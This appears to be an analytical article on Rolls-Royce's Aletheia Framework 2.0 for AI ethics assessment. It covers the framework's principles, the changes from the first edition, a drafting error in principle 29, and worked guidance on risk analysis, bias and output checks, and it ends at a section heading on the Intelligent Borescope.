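# Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework 2.0: what changed, how to use it, and who has adopted it

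## What the framework is and why Rolls-Royce released it free

The Aletheia Framework is a checklist for judging whether an application of artificial intelligence (AI) is ethical and whether people can trust its outputs. Rolls-Royce, the British maker of aircraft engines and power systems, wrote it to answer a question about its own inspections and published it free in December 2020. Version 2.0 followed in December 2021. The name comes from the Greek goddess of trust and disclosure, according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Rolls-Royce's press release for the first edition.

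The checklist has 32 numbered requirements, which Rolls-Royce calls realisation principles. For each one, a project team either supplies evidence that it has met the requirement or explains why the requirement does not apply. The list fits on a single page, and Rolls-Royce intends it for developers, risk managers, ethics teams and executives deciding whether a project should go ahead. Teams assess their own projects, and Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* acknowledges that the method presupposes its users have good intentions and some awareness of safety, and that a superficial assessment has little value.

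### Areas, contexts, ethics and principles

The principles fall into three areas. Social impact covers the people an AI system may affect inside and outside the organisation. Accuracy/trust covers whether the system is safe, unbiased and reliable. Governance covers data, security and accountability. Each area contains several topics, called contexts, such as bias or data protection. Each context has an ethic, which states in general terms what ought to be the case and leads to one or more realisation principles. The areas, contexts and numbering are the same in both editions.

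| Area | Contexts, with the numbers of their principles |
|---|---|
| Social impact (1–9) | Benefits (1–2), human impact (3–7), communication (8), loss of skills (9) |
| Accuracy/trust (10–21) | Safety (10), transparency and traceability (11–14), bias (15), validity and reliability (16–20), sparse data (21) |
| Governance (22–32) | Data protection (22–26), export control (27), confidential information (28), cyber security (29), accountability (30), responsibility for decisions (31), re-use across processes (32) |

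In the safety context, for example, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021) starts with the ethic that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime. Principle 10 turns this into a task by requiring the team to carry out a formal risk analysis, with particular attention to hazards to human safety. Under "human impact", a broad ethic about positive social change becomes a duty to work out early, with the human resources department and employees, which jobs will change and who could retrain.

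The chain is looser elsewhere. Fifteen of the 32 principles, on matters as different as export control and sparse training data, share one ethic: "For AI to succeed it must be trusted." This describes a condition for success but gives an assessor little help in deciding how much evidence is enough. A project can also satisfy the benefits context on commercial grounds alone. Principle 1 calls for an improvement in people's well-being, but principle 2 accepts a business case for greater competitiveness "instead of" it, and the ethic above both principles counts commercial prosperity as a form of good.

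### Inputs and outputs

Rolls-Royce designed the framework so that an assessor does not have to look inside the algorithm. The assessor considers the inputs, mainly the training data and its origin, and the outputs. Principles 16 to 20 set up checks on outputs and data flow while the system is in use.

Warren East, then Rolls-Royce's chief executive, gave the reasons in a September 2020 speech, *Trusting artificial intelligence for good*. He argued that regulation was moving towards "opening the black box", meaning direct inspection of algorithms. This would force businesses to reveal sensitive and proprietary work, and regulators would find it hard to do. His main objection was that an inspection gives only a snapshot of an algorithm that continues to learn. Checks on an algorithm's outputs cost comparatively little, and a company can repeat them every few minutes.

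The snapshot argument holds for a system that keeps learning after release. If a developer freezes the model and updates it only occasionally, an inspection stays valid until the next update, and the only remaining reasons not to inspect the algorithm are secrecy and difficulty. Rolls-Royce also concedes in its FAQ that output checks show that something has gone wrong but not what, so the team has to find the cause by other means.

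Rolls-Royce is stricter in manufacturing than in the Aletheia Framework. *How to Build-in Quality* (2020), its guide to quality assurance, says that checking outputs will at best expose faulty products, and that a good process also controls its inputs and internal variables. By that standard, the framework covers an AI system's inputs and outputs but much less of its internal workings. Principle 11 covers a little of those workings. In the first edition, it required the team to state where its algorithms came from, and in version 2.0 it also requires the team to assess them for bias.

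### Origin in robot inspection

The framework came out of a proposal to have robots inspect critical components. Rolls-Royce had to satisfy itself that the inspections would be reliable and that using them was the right decision. Rolls-Royce (2020), the first public announcement of the work, calls this an internal assurance challenge. RCR Wireless News' *Rolls-Royce intros ‘breakthrough’ framework for ethical AI in Industry 4.0* reports that the investigation took 12 months.

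Rolls-Royce started work on the framework to address the ethics of job losses from automation, according to UNSW Business School's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, an interview with Lee Glazier, who led the assurance team that built it. Glazier thinks a company should hand over a task such as manual inspection in a dark room once an AI system does it as well as people do, but must then look after the people whose jobs change.

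Glazier's team worked with colleagues in ethics, data science, manufacturing engineering and human resources, and held discussions with trade unions and works councils. It is less clear how much the unions shaped the text. Caroline Gorski, who headed the company's data unit, R2 Data Labs, told a Chatham House audience in early 2022 that the trade union took part "right from the very beginning". In 2020, East said only that the company had taken its UK union representatives through the work and received a positive response. Both accounts come from the company. The text does provide for discussion with employees or their representatives, in principles 4, 5 and 8.

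The technical principles also reflect the industrial setting. Machines such as jet engines rarely fail, so the data contain few failures for an algorithm to learn from. Gorski gave the example of a data set with 200 million lines and seven failure events. To train a model on such data, engineers have to generate artificial examples or deliberately give the rare events more weight. Principle 15 therefore allows a deliberate bias for detecting anomalies, though it otherwise calls for training data free of unintentional or unethical bias. Principle 21 requires the team to state how sparse its data are and to justify the effect on the output.

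Glazier's team drew the framework's ethical content mainly from the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, the Asilomar AI Principles, a draft European Parliament report on industrial policy for AI and robotics, and *Developing an Ethical Future for AI* by GoodCorporation, a business ethics consultancy. Glazier told UNSW Business School that such guidance was excellent but generally ran to 100 pages, which no data scientist would read. The team condensed it to one page and added a requirement for evidence.

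### The engineering method behind it

Rolls-Royce based the framework's procedures on how it manages jet engine safety. The clearest example is process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA), an engineering method that lists how a process can fail and ranks the failures by risk. *The Aletheia Framework* (2020), the first edition, required one PFMEA for hazards to people (principle 10) and another for the transfer of knowledge from one AI system to another (principle 32). Version 2.0 accepts other formal methods.

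To carry out a PFMEA, a team divides a process into steps and asks of each step how it could fail, what the effects would be and what could cause the failure. It then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how likely the cause is, and detection how likely the failure is to escape the existing controls, so that 10 is the worst score on every scale. The product is the risk priority number:

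risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

As an illustration, take an invented AI system that inspects metal parts, with scores from a worked example in Rolls-Royce's quality guide:

- The system passes a part with a serious defect. Severity is 8, occurrence 6 and detection 5, which gives 8 × 6 × 5 = 240.
- The system rejects a sound part, and no later step would reveal the mistake. Severity is 4, occurrence 6 and detection 10, which gives 4 × 6 × 10 = 240.

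The two failures have equal totals but different risks. The scores only rank failures, so a total of 400 does not necessarily mean twice the risk of 200. The guide's general rule is to consider severity first, then severity multiplied by occurrence. The missed defect scores 48 on the second measure and the wrongly rejected part scores 24, so the team should deal with the missed defect first. Readers of a completed assessment therefore need the separate scores as well as the total.

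### Release and motives

East announced the framework on 2 September 2020 at the AI Summit of London Tech Week and promised to publish it under a Creative Commons licence. Rolls-Royce published it on 14 December 2020. In autumn 2021, *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December* (Gorski, 2021) previewed a revision that would incorporate the criticism the company had received. Rolls-Royce released version 2.0, with a new bias assessment tool, on 14 December 2021.

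Rolls-Royce said it released the framework mainly to build public trust in AI. It regarded mistrust as one of the biggest barriers to the wide use of AI and hoped a practical method would reduce it. The company also invited critique from other AI practitioners and said it would seek partnerships with interested organisations. East said in the September speech that the company sought no commercial return beyond what using the framework would bring to its own business and customers, and that some things "you just need to give away", expecting wider growth to follow.

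That qualification about its own business matters because Rolls-Royce sells safety-critical products and needs employees, customers and regulators to accept the AI it uses on those products. It also has proprietary algorithms to protect, and would have less reason to fear demands to inspect them if checking outputs became the accepted way to assure AI. East did not name this as a motive, but used the same speech to argue against such inspection and promise free publication. The free release did not cover all of the company's AI frameworks. Glazier later described the Aletheia Framework as one of six, the other five of which set out a route to certifying AI for safety-critical use. Glazier told UNSW Business School that Aletheia was free "because it's the ethical framework".

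Early interest was modest. By autumn 2021, less than a year after publication, people had downloaded the framework nearly 2,000 times, according to Gorski. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how many people used the framework to assess anything.

Rolls-Royce also shared the framework with public bodies, though none of these contacts amounts to an endorsement. It sent the framework to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was then consulting on AI ethics. Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO assistant director-general, called the contact "an initial exchange" and gave no opinion of the framework. Bhangu, a regional president of Rolls-Royce, wrote in *Strengthening Our Future With Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the company had also shown it to the leaders of two British bodies, the government's Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics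 and Innovation, to look for ways to cooperate.

### The claim that reviewers had seen nothing as advanced

Before publication, Rolls-Royce asked outside experts to compare the framework with their own organisations' versions. The company calls this a peer review and has described the result in increasingly strong terms. In September 2020 it reported that the framework and its checking process had turned out to be new. By December Glazier said that "no other organisation had progressed as far as we had". In the later FAQ, the company wrote that all the experts "hadn't seen anything as concise and practical", or as advanced on trustworthiness.

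Rolls-Royce has not named these experts, and no published review has been found. Its accounts also differ on the experts' sectors: the September 2020 list includes the automotive industry, the December one omits it, and the FAQ includes it along with legal experts but not government ones. Engineering News' *Rolls-Royce reports breakthroughs in practical artificial intelligence ethics* repeated the September list without naming anyone. The framework is also listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but Rolls-Royce wrote the entry, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

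One commentator on record is Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Institute for Ethical AI in Education. He said in Rolls-Royce (2021), the press release for version 2.0, that he had "commented on the original version", but did not say whether this was before publication. He praised the overlap between the issues the framework covers and those in education, but did not praise it as more advanced than the alternatives.

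There were many alternatives by then. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) lists ten assessment frameworks dated 2018 to 2020, including Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and guidance on auditing AI from the British data protection regulator. Practical frameworks therefore already existed, though the company says in the FAQ that none went as far as it needed in practical application.

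Rolls-Royce has a stronger case for the narrower claim that practical guidance was lacking. *No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks* (Qiang, Rhim and Moon, 2023) cites a 2020 review of 106 tools and frameworks, the vast majority of which gave little guidance on how to put them into practice. But Qiang and colleagues also applied four frameworks to an AI product from a Canadian health start-up. The European Union's guidelines took about nine hours, which supports Glazier's complaint about length, while the Canadian assessment took about 90 minutes, so a short, usable procedure was available elsewhere. The four did not include the Aletheia Framework, so the study does not show how it would have compared. The framework's combination of an ethics checklist with continuous checks on outputs may well have been unusual in 2020, but the evidence that it was the most advanced of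 its kind is the company's report of what unnamed people told it.

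## What changed between the first edition and version 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the 32 realisation principles in the same order. Rolls-Royce reworded 20 of them and left 12 unchanged (2, 8, 13, 14, 15, 21, 22, 23, 26, 27, 30 and 31). It did not change the ethics or the foreword, so the ethic that 15 principles share is as vague as before.

The version 2.0 booklet does not list the changes. In its press release, Rolls-Royce said it had tried the framework with a music start-up and a group of cancer specialists to hear "how it can be more user-friendly and flexible". Many of the edits fit that aim. Others add work, mostly on bias, and a few weaken a requirement.

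| Principle | First edition | Version 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show that the system improves employees' well-being | Employees "and/or the general public" | Easier to use elsewhere |
| 3 | State where human interaction with the system starts and ends | Also understand effects on human factors and behaviour, and mitigate them where necessary | Stricter |
| 4, 5 | Explore retraining with employee representatives, "very early" | Explore retraining or redeployment with employees or their representatives, "early" | Easier to use elsewhere, but looser |
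| 6, 7 | Consider harm to external suppliers | Consider harm to any supplier and, as appropriate, customers | Stricter |
| 9 | Decide whether skills need to be kept | Decide whether they need to be kept "for the good of the business" | Looser |
| 10 | Carry out a PFMEA | Carry out any formal risk analysis | Easier to use elsewhere |
| 11 | State the origin of the algorithms | Also assess them for bias or discrimination | Stricter |
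| 12 | State the origin of the training data | Also use good-quality, representative data | Stricter |
| 18 | Check the same data independently | Check a proportion of the data; a person may do it | Easier to use elsewhere, but looser |
| 20 | Use an error-detecting code where appropriate | Consider one where appropriate | Slightly looser |
| 24 | Protect data from access without permission | Also follow "privacy by design and by default" | Stricter |
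| 25 | The system shall be able to find, correct and erase a person's data | Any data storage system should be able to do so | Looser |
| 28 | A certified IT security expert approves the protection of confidential information | An IT security expert approves it | Easier to use elsewhere, but looser |
| 29 | A certified IT security expert approves all systems | Repeats principle 28 | Loses a requirement, apparently by mistake |
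| 32 | Carry out a separate PFMEA before transferring knowledge between AI systems | Use any formal method | Easier to use elsewhere, but looser |

### Employees, customers and the public

In the first edition, only benefits to employees counted under principle 1. That suited a factory but made little sense for a hospital or school, where most of the people meant to benefit are not staff. Version 2.0 also counts benefits to the general public. Because the new wording is "and/or", a project can now meet principle 1 without benefiting employees.

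Principles 6 and 7 deal with harm to other businesses. The first edition required a team to analyse whether its system would threaten the sustainability of the external supply chain, and to talk to affected suppliers as soon as possible to give them time to adapt. Rolls-Royce removed the word "external", so the principles also cover suppliers within the same company, and extended both duties to customers. The duty towards customers is weaker because it uses "should" rather than "shall" and applies only "as appropriate".

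The revision did less for the general public than for customers. Teams can now count a benefit to the public, but principles 6 and 7 do not require them to look for harm to people who are neither suppliers nor customers. Those people's main protection comes from the principles on safety, discrimination and personal data.

Principle 3 became much more demanding. The first edition only required a team to say where a person's work ended and the machine's began. Version 2.0 also requires the team to understand how the system affects human factors, meaning the abilities, limits and habits that people bring to their work, and to deal with any harmful effects. For instance, an inspector who works beside a reliable AI system may gradually stop looking closely at the parts it passes. The principle now covers analytics as well as AI and robotics, and it applies to "any deployments" rather than only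 new ones, which includes systems already in use.

The changes to principles 4 and 5 strengthen some protections for employees and weaken others. Version 2.0 adds redeployment to retraining as an option for people whose jobs change. It also lets a company consult employees directly instead of through their representatives, which helps small firms with no union or works council but could let a unionised company bypass its union. The wording on timing is weaker too, since "very early" became "early" and "as soon as" became "when". Principle 8, which Rolls-Royce did not change, recommends frequent discussion with employee representatives, so an assessor can raise the matter under that principle if a unionised company has left out its union.

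Under principle 9, the team considers whether the organisation needs to keep skills that an AI system makes redundant. Version 2.0 adds that this should be "for the good of the business". The first edition left room to consider public safety as well as the employer's interests, which could matter for a skill such as an airline engineer's ability to inspect a part by hand.

### Risk analysis and bias

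The first edition required a PFMEA, which suited Rolls-Royce because its engineers already knew the method. Version 2.0 lets a hospital or a software company use a different risk analysis procedure if it already has one. This makes assessments harder to compare, because a PFMEA always yields the same three scores, while a "formal risk analysis" could be anything from a detailed fault study to a short risk register.

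Rolls-Royce made the same substitution in principle 32, which covers the transfer of knowledge from one AI system to another, but also weakened the duty. The first edition required a full risk assessment "in addition to" the one under principle 10. Version 2.0 omits those words and recommends the assessment with "should". A team could therefore argue that its general risk analysis already covers the transfer. That would be a poor reading, because a model that works well on one engine type may fail on another for reasons not covered in that analysis. The revised principle still requires the team to identify serious events, their causes and a way to detect them, and to hold a formal review before going ahead.

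Version 2.0 is stricter on bias. In the first edition, principles 11 and 12 covered where the algorithms and training data came from, to help engineers trace the root cause of a later failure. Knowing the origin does little to prevent a failure. Version 2.0 requires that the algorithms be assessed for bias or discrimination and that the training data be representative and of good quality.

The new duty in principle 11 appears to conflict with Rolls-Royce's claim, repeated in the version 2.0 press release, that the framework does not scrutinise algorithms. The two are compatible if the team looks for bias without examining the algorithm, by comparing how the system treats different groups. This may not reveal the cause of any bias the team finds. Rolls-Royce accepts in a note to the principle that bias may be hard to assess in complex systems, and refers readers to its new bias assessment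 tool.

Principle 12 now conflicts with principle 15, which Rolls-Royce left unchanged and which allows a deliberate bias for detecting anomalies. Representative data ordinarily reflect what the system will encounter in use. Where failures are as rare as in Gorski's example, a representative sample would contain almost none to learn from, so a useful training set would need a higher proportion of failures than occurs in use. The booklet does not resolve this conflict. A sensible team would state what its data are meant to represent, such as the range of operating conditions, and separately list any events it has deliberately made more common.

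### Checks on outputs

Rolls-Royce edited all five checks, mostly to make them clearer. The sense check in principle 16 used to compare "inputs with likely outputs", which is hard to picture. It now compares actual outputs with the likely range of outputs. The edits to principles 17 and 19 do not change the task.

Principle 18 changed in substance. It requires an independent check of the system's results by a method the organisation has already approved. The first edition referred to "the same data", which suggests that the independent method should process all the data the AI system does. Version 2.0 accepts a check on "a proportion of the same data" and allows a person to carry it out. Organisations without a second, approved algorithm can therefore meet the principle, and an experienced specialist may check the results better than another algorithm with similar faults.

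The booklet sets no minimum proportion for the sample, and a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a system makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a specialist checks a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the sample contains none of the wrong ones. A specialist who checked half would miss all ten only about once in a thousand samples. Anyone judging an assessment should therefore check how large the sample was and why the team chose that size.

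### Privacy and security

Principle 24 now refers to "privacy by design and by default", a principle of European data protection law. It means that developers build in protection from the start and the most protective settings apply unless someone changes them. The first edition required only that the system prevent unauthorised access.

Principle 25, by contrast, became narrower. Originally, the architecture of the whole system had to allow the organisation to find a person's data and remove "every trace" on demand. Version 2.0 recommends this for data storage systems only. A trained model can retain personal details after the organisation has deleted the records it learned from, so under the original wording a team would have had to consider the model as well as the database. Rolls-Royce may have wanted a requirement that teams could meet, since removing one person's influence from a trained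 model can mean retraining it. The law may still require more than principle 25 does.

Version 2.0 no longer requires the security expert in principle 28 to be certified. This helps small organisations and matches the Rolls-Royce FAQ, which advises companies with no IT expert to do what they can and explain why a step is unsuitable or currently out of reach. But without a certificate, readers have less basis for judging whether the expert was competent, so it would be reasonable to expect the evidence to include the person's qualifications or experience.

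### The error in principle 29

Principle 29 is the only one in the cyber security context. In the first edition, it required a certified IT security expert to assess and approve all systems. In the booklet for version 2.0, it repeats principle 28 word for word and concerns only confidential information.

The repetition of principle 28's text under principle 29 is almost certainly a drafting error. Rolls-Royce would have little reason to repeat a requirement in a list meant to be short, and the context for principle 29 is still called "cyber security". In an adaptation of the framework for cancer care, which Rolls-Royce labels version 2.0, principle 29 still has an IT security expert assess and approve all systems, but it drops the word "certified", as principle 28 does in the booklet. The most likely explanation is that Rolls-Royce meant to delete "certified" from both principles and then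 pasted the text of principle 28 over principle 29.

The cancer-care worksheet mixes the two editions, so it is not conclusive evidence. Its principle 11 has the new text on bias, while principles 12 and 19 keep the old wording. It may come from a draft that Rolls-Royce had only partly revised. The booklet and the FAQ also show signs of hasty editing. Principle 11 in the booklet has the placeholder "[link]" where the address of the bias tool should be, and the FAQ has three such gaps.

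Because of this mistake, a team that follows the booklet literally can mark both principles as not applicable if its AI system handles no confidential information, and never have anyone review the system's security. An attacker could still tamper with such a system. For example, a robot that inspects metal parts might use no secret data, but it could pass defective parts if someone manipulated it.

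Teams that use the general A3 worksheet should check the wording of principle 29 in their copy before they start. Whatever the wording, it is safest to have a security expert assess the whole system and to record the result under that principle. Likewise, an auditor should not accept evidence for principle 29 that covers only confidential information.

### The rest of the toolkit

Much of what was new in version 2.0 lay outside the checklist. The first edition was already available as a free worksheet, according to Rolls-Royce's *Our artificial intelligence ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture*, so the worksheet itself was not an addition. The Rolls-Royce download page now offers nine files:

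- the booklet, which sets out the contexts, ethics and principles
- the A3 worksheet, on which a team records its evidence
- the bias assessment tool, an Excel template
- a guide to using the bias assessment tool
- the FAQ
- a map showing how the framework relates to the stages of an AI product's life
- an example worksheet from Musiio, the music start-up
- an example worksheet for the Intelligent Borescope, a Rolls-Royce product for inspecting the inside of engines
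- the adaptation for cancer care, which Rolls-Royce also lists as an example worksheet

The bias tool is the main addition. The first edition focused on ethical questions before a project began and on the system's outputs once it was running. It offered less help during development, when a team selects data and trains a model, and Rolls-Royce presents the tool as filling that gap. The lifecycle map is also useful because not all 32 principles apply at every stage. A team that tries to address them all at the outset will lack the operating data that several require.

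In the foreword, Rolls-Royce says that organisations following the framework "can be sure" their project is fair, trustworthy and ethical. On the download page, the company says only that the framework can help reassure people that an organisation has fully considered the ethics and that the AI is as fair as possible. It also offers the material without any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose. An assessor should rely on the more modest description.

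### After version 2.0

Version 2.0 appears to be the latest edition. It is the only one on the download page, and the OECD's catalogue entry lists no later one. In the FAQ, Rolls-Royce said it expected a short checklist to be easy to update as AI developed. It also announced work on validating training data, test data and the continuing flow of data into a system, which it called a big gap worldwide. None of the nine files is devoted to data validation, although the bias tool covers part of it.

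The lack of a later edition is most noticeable with generative AI. Version 2.0 came out about a year before ChatGPT, and its principles are written for teams that know their training data. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model often cannot state where all the training data came from, as principle 12 requires, or show that the data are representative. The company can record and explain the omission, but the booklet has no guidance on what to do instead.

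Glazier later worked on the other five of the six planned frameworks, which concern certifying AI for safety-critical uses. These five are separate from the versions for music, cancer care and education, which use or adapt the ethics checklist.

TechInformed gives the example of engine components that airlines have traditionally replaced after a fixed number of flights. An AI model can estimate the actual stress on each component, so that one used on shorter or gentler flights stays in service longer. If the estimate is wrong, a worn part could remain in an engine. Glazier told the AI Summit in London that this use of AI was safety-critical and therefore needed regulatory approval, and he presented the five checks as the way to satisfy regulators. The free checklist includes those checks, but the five certification frameworks are not among the downloads.

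It is unclear how far the work has progressed. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Lee Glazier* names a governance system called QA4AI, which is "proposed to assure" fully automated AI, including in potentially safety-critical settings. The AI Summit London's *Lee Glazier* and the OECD's *Lee Glazier*, also biographies, refer to a "complete assurance process". When UNSW Business School interviewed him, however, Glazier was still developing the set of six. QA4AI may be another name for the five certification frameworks, but the biographies do not connect the two.

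Glazier also told UNSW Business School about meetings with three unnamed regulators and the Ministry of Defence, describing the regulators as "very positive" and the ministry as "very interested". The school called negotiating a route to fully autonomous safety-critical AI a global first. Neither cited a certificate or formal decision from any of these bodies, so the talks are evidence of interest rather than approval.

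## Carrying out an assessment with version 2.0

An assessment starts before the team builds anything and continues for as long as the AI system is in use. The team can follow the order in Rolls-Royce's lifecycle map. It first screens the project for concerns and divides the work on the principles among its members. It then investigates bias while developing the model, designs the five checks and completes the checklist. An integrity expert assesses and approves the system, and the team runs the five checks once the system is making decisions.

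### Screening the project

The map has a single screening question: "Are there concerns around social impacts, accuracy/trust, or governance?" Inside Rolls-Royce, project teams answer a set of "sentencing questions". In engineering, sentencing a part means deciding what to do with it after inspection. Glazier told UNSW Business School that employees had at first feared "another piece of governance", but that the screening keeps the burden down because only about 0.1% of projects go on to the full form.

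That figure is a poor guide to how often AI raises ethical questions, since most Rolls-Royce projects do not involve AI. An organisation that screens only AI projects would probably see a much higher share.

Rolls-Royce does not offer its sentencing questions as a separate download, so other organisations have to write their own. The framework's three areas are a reasonable starting point. A team could ask whether the system might change anyone's job, injure someone, treat some groups worse than others, or handle personal or confidential data. A project that raises no concerns at this stage skips every later safeguard, so the team should record who answered the questions and their reasons, and ask them again if the system's purpose changes.

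### Filling in the worksheet

Every row of the worksheet needs an entry, because Rolls-Royce asks teams in the FAQ to consider all 32 principles and give a clear reason for any that does not apply at the time. This resolves an apparent conflict between the booklet, which describes the principles as challenges that "must be satisfied" before an organisation considers its project trustworthy and ethical, and the FAQ, which states that not all of them will be relevant to every project.

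A small company may be unable to afford some steps, as the start-up Musiio was, but a principle still applies even if meeting it is too expensive. The team should mark that row "not yet met", with a name and a date, and use "not applicable" only for irrelevant principles. By the booklet's standard, it should not call the project trustworthy and ethical while any row is still marked "not yet met".

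Rolls-Royce accepts many forms of evidence, including written explanations, code libraries, and links to existing documents and data stores. The evidence must be robust enough for the person signing off the product to judge that the ethic will be realised in use. A team may leave out proprietary details, but the evidence section should explain the omission.

A hypothetical factory photographs 10,000 metal parts a day, one image per part, and uses an AI system to pass or reject them. A useful entry for principle 15 would link to a table of the training images by part type, supplier, lighting and defect, name the person who checked the table, and list the defects that the team deliberately made more common in the training data. An entry that said only "we checked the training data for bias" would give a reviewer nothing to examine.

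For Principle 14, which concerns the improvement over a human, the team would record the share of defects that inspectors find, the share it expects the system to find and, later, the share the system actually finds. The last figure and the operating results from the five checks are available only after release. At sign-off, the team can supply the design of the checks and the results of a trial, then add the operating data later.

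If the factory's system holds no personal data, the team states this under principle 22 and can mark principles 23, 25 and 26 as not applicable. The team should check the system's logs first, because a record of which inspector overruled the system is also personal data.

### Assessing bias

The evidence for principles 11, 12 and 15 comes from this stage. According to the lifecycle map, a team also completes the bias assessment tool if the system is so complex that the risk of bias is hard to judge.

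Glazier created the tool, which takes a team through identifying, assessing and mitigating the risk of bias in the requirements, algorithms and data. In the press release for version 2.0, Rolls-Royce says the tool comes from a "tried and tested" method of managing risk in very complex and novel systems. It does not name the method or describe any scoring, so it is unclear whether the tool uses the three PFMEA scores.

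The invented factory shows why a team should examine all three places:

- Bias can enter through the requirements if the specification mentions cracks but not corrosion. The system may then meet its specification and still pass corroded parts.
- Bias can enter through the algorithm if it shrinks every image to the same size, which makes fine cracks on large parts harder to see.
- Bias can enter through the data if nearly all the training images come from one supplier, because the system may then perform worse on parts from another.

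More training images would help with the last problem but not the first, which someone has to correct in the specification. The team should therefore record where each risk arises as well as how they addressed it.

### Obtaining sign-off

Several people take part in the approval. Principle 30 requires a named business owner who is ultimately accountable for the system's outcomes. Under principle 31, the developer and the tester are jointly accountable for the algorithm, and each states how they gained confidence in their part of the work. The lifecycle map adds the integrity expert, whom the booklet does not mention. At Rolls-Royce, Glazier has reviewed projects himself, and told UNSW Business School that teams know he will be looking.

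Neither the booklet nor the map says what qualifies someone as an integrity expert, or requires that person to be independent of the project. A small company would do better to give the job to someone it has not named under principle 30 or 31 than to the developer, even if the developer knows more about AI.

The FAQ's test for evidence works badly for the 15 principles that share the ethic "For AI to succeed it must be trusted", because nobody can judge from a worksheet whether people will trust a system. For those principles, it makes more sense for the reviewer to compare the evidence with the wording of the principle.

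At Rolls-Royce, the framework is one part of a Digital Product Integrity Passport, a suite of assurance checks and processes within the company's management system. An outside organisation that completes the worksheet has therefore done only part of what a Rolls-Royce product goes through.

### The five checks

The five checks work as follows:

- The sense check (principle 16) compares the system's results with the range of likely results.
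- The continuous test (principle 17) repeatedly runs the system on existing or synthetic data for which the organisation has already approved the answers.
- The independent check (principle 18) assesses a proportion of the same data by a separate, approved method, which may be a person. Rolls-Royce's everyday example is a customer who uses last year's energy costs to check whether a different supplier would be cheaper.
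- The comprehensiveness check (principle 19) establishes whether the system has made the right number of assessments.
- The data integrity check (principle 20) confirms that data arrive unaltered. In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number under a special form of binary arithmetic, and sends the remainder along with the data. The receiver repeats the division, and a different remainder reveals damage.

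In the invented factory, the system normally rejects 150 to 250 parts a day. For each check, the table gives a fault it would reveal and a related fault it could miss.

| Check | Fault | What the team sees | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense check | A lamp fails, and the system takes shadows for cracks | Rejections rise to 1,900 a day | A dirty lens hides some cracks, and rejections fall from 200 to 160, which is within the normal range |
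| Continuous test | A software update blurs fine detail | The system misses 12 of 100 known defects in stored images that it used to find | The dirty lens, because stored images do not pass through the camera |
| Independent check | A new supplier's parts have a defect that is absent from the training and test images | An inspector finds the defect in a part that the system passed | A rare error that is not in the inspector's sample |
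| Comprehensiveness check | A server restarts and loses 60 images | There are 10,000 parts but only 9,940 results | The system skips 60 parts and assesses 60 others twice, so the total is right |
| Data integrity check | A faulty network connection damages an image | The remainders do not match | An image that was already blurred when it left the camera |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. For example, matching results to serial numbers would reveal the parts the system skipped. The dirty lens is a harder problem, because an inspector who looks only at the images may miss the same cracks as the system. Principle 18 requires an assessment of "the same data", but this factory's inspector should examine the physical parts.

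The independent check's chance of catching errors also depends on the sample size. Suppose the system is wrong about 0.5% of parts, or 50 a day, and an inspector examines a random 200. The chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The inspector would have to examine about 600 parts to reduce that chance to 5%. If the factory instead kept to 200 a day, the chance of finding no errors in five days would be below 1%, but by then the system would have made about 250 errors.

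Readers of a completed worksheet should be similarly careful with a clean result. If an inspector finds no errors in 200 parts, the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. In this factory, that could still mean almost 150 errors a day.

The more often a check runs, the fewer parts need re-inspecting when it fails. If the factory runs around the clock and repeats the continuous test every hour, a failed test means re-inspecting about 420 parts. With a daily test, it could mean 10,000. The team should decide in advance who receives the alert, who can stop the system and what happens to the parts it has already passed. Rolls-Royce says the checks are meant to let people intervene, but the five principles do not require a plan for doing so.

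### Engine monitoring

Rolls-Royce developed its approach to checking outputs on a system that monitors aircraft engines in flight. By 2020, the system covered more than 11,000 engines, about 3,000 of them in the air at any one time, according to Rolls-Royce's *Ethical AI in operational practice* (2020). It takes three minutes to turn data from an aircraft into information for an engineer, who may then arrange for a crew to change an oil filter when the aircraft lands.

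The AI analyses the data in 26 dimensions at once, which makes the task too complex for engineers to specify what it should look for. Instead, it learns what a healthy engine looks like and alerts an engineer to anything unusual. Rolls-Royce decided to run independent checks alongside the AI instead of explaining how the algorithm works.

TechInformed reported that Glazier described these checks at the AI Summit in London. For the continuous test, the system processes data from half a million flights every 12 minutes, and Rolls-Royce compares the result with a known answer to 10 decimal places. East said in 2020 that the company could monitor 6,000 to 8,000 flights a day, so each test covers the equivalent of two to three months of traffic. For the independent check, Rolls-Royce runs the same data through different algorithms.

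Glazier argued that a malfunctioning system would almost never produce the right answer to 10 decimal places. A match is therefore good evidence that the software still works as it did when Rolls-Royce approved the answer. It does not show that the system will recognise a new kind of engine fault, because the stored flights would not include one. An exact test also suits a model that stays fixed between updates. If a model kept learning, its answers would change slightly even when it was working well, and the team would have to allow a margin or approve new answers. The exact test therefore fits poorly with East's argument that output checks are needed because algorithms evolve all the time.

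Two different algorithms are also not necessarily independent. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, an article on cancer treatment, warns that AI systems with the same training data and underlying approach would probably share weaknesses, and suggests pairing systems that differ in approach, training data or both. A team that relies on a second AI system for principle 18 should record how it differs from the first.

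The monitoring service is not safety-critical, because engines undergo thorough inspections before they fly. Its record is therefore weaker evidence for uses in which nobody would catch the AI's mistakes. *Learning to Trust Black Box Artificial Intelligence* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, 2021) welcomes the five checks but points out that Rolls-Royce already had a record of success with engines. It asks whether the same checks would be enough for a new company with a dangerous product, but gives no definite answer.

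### The Intelligent Borescope

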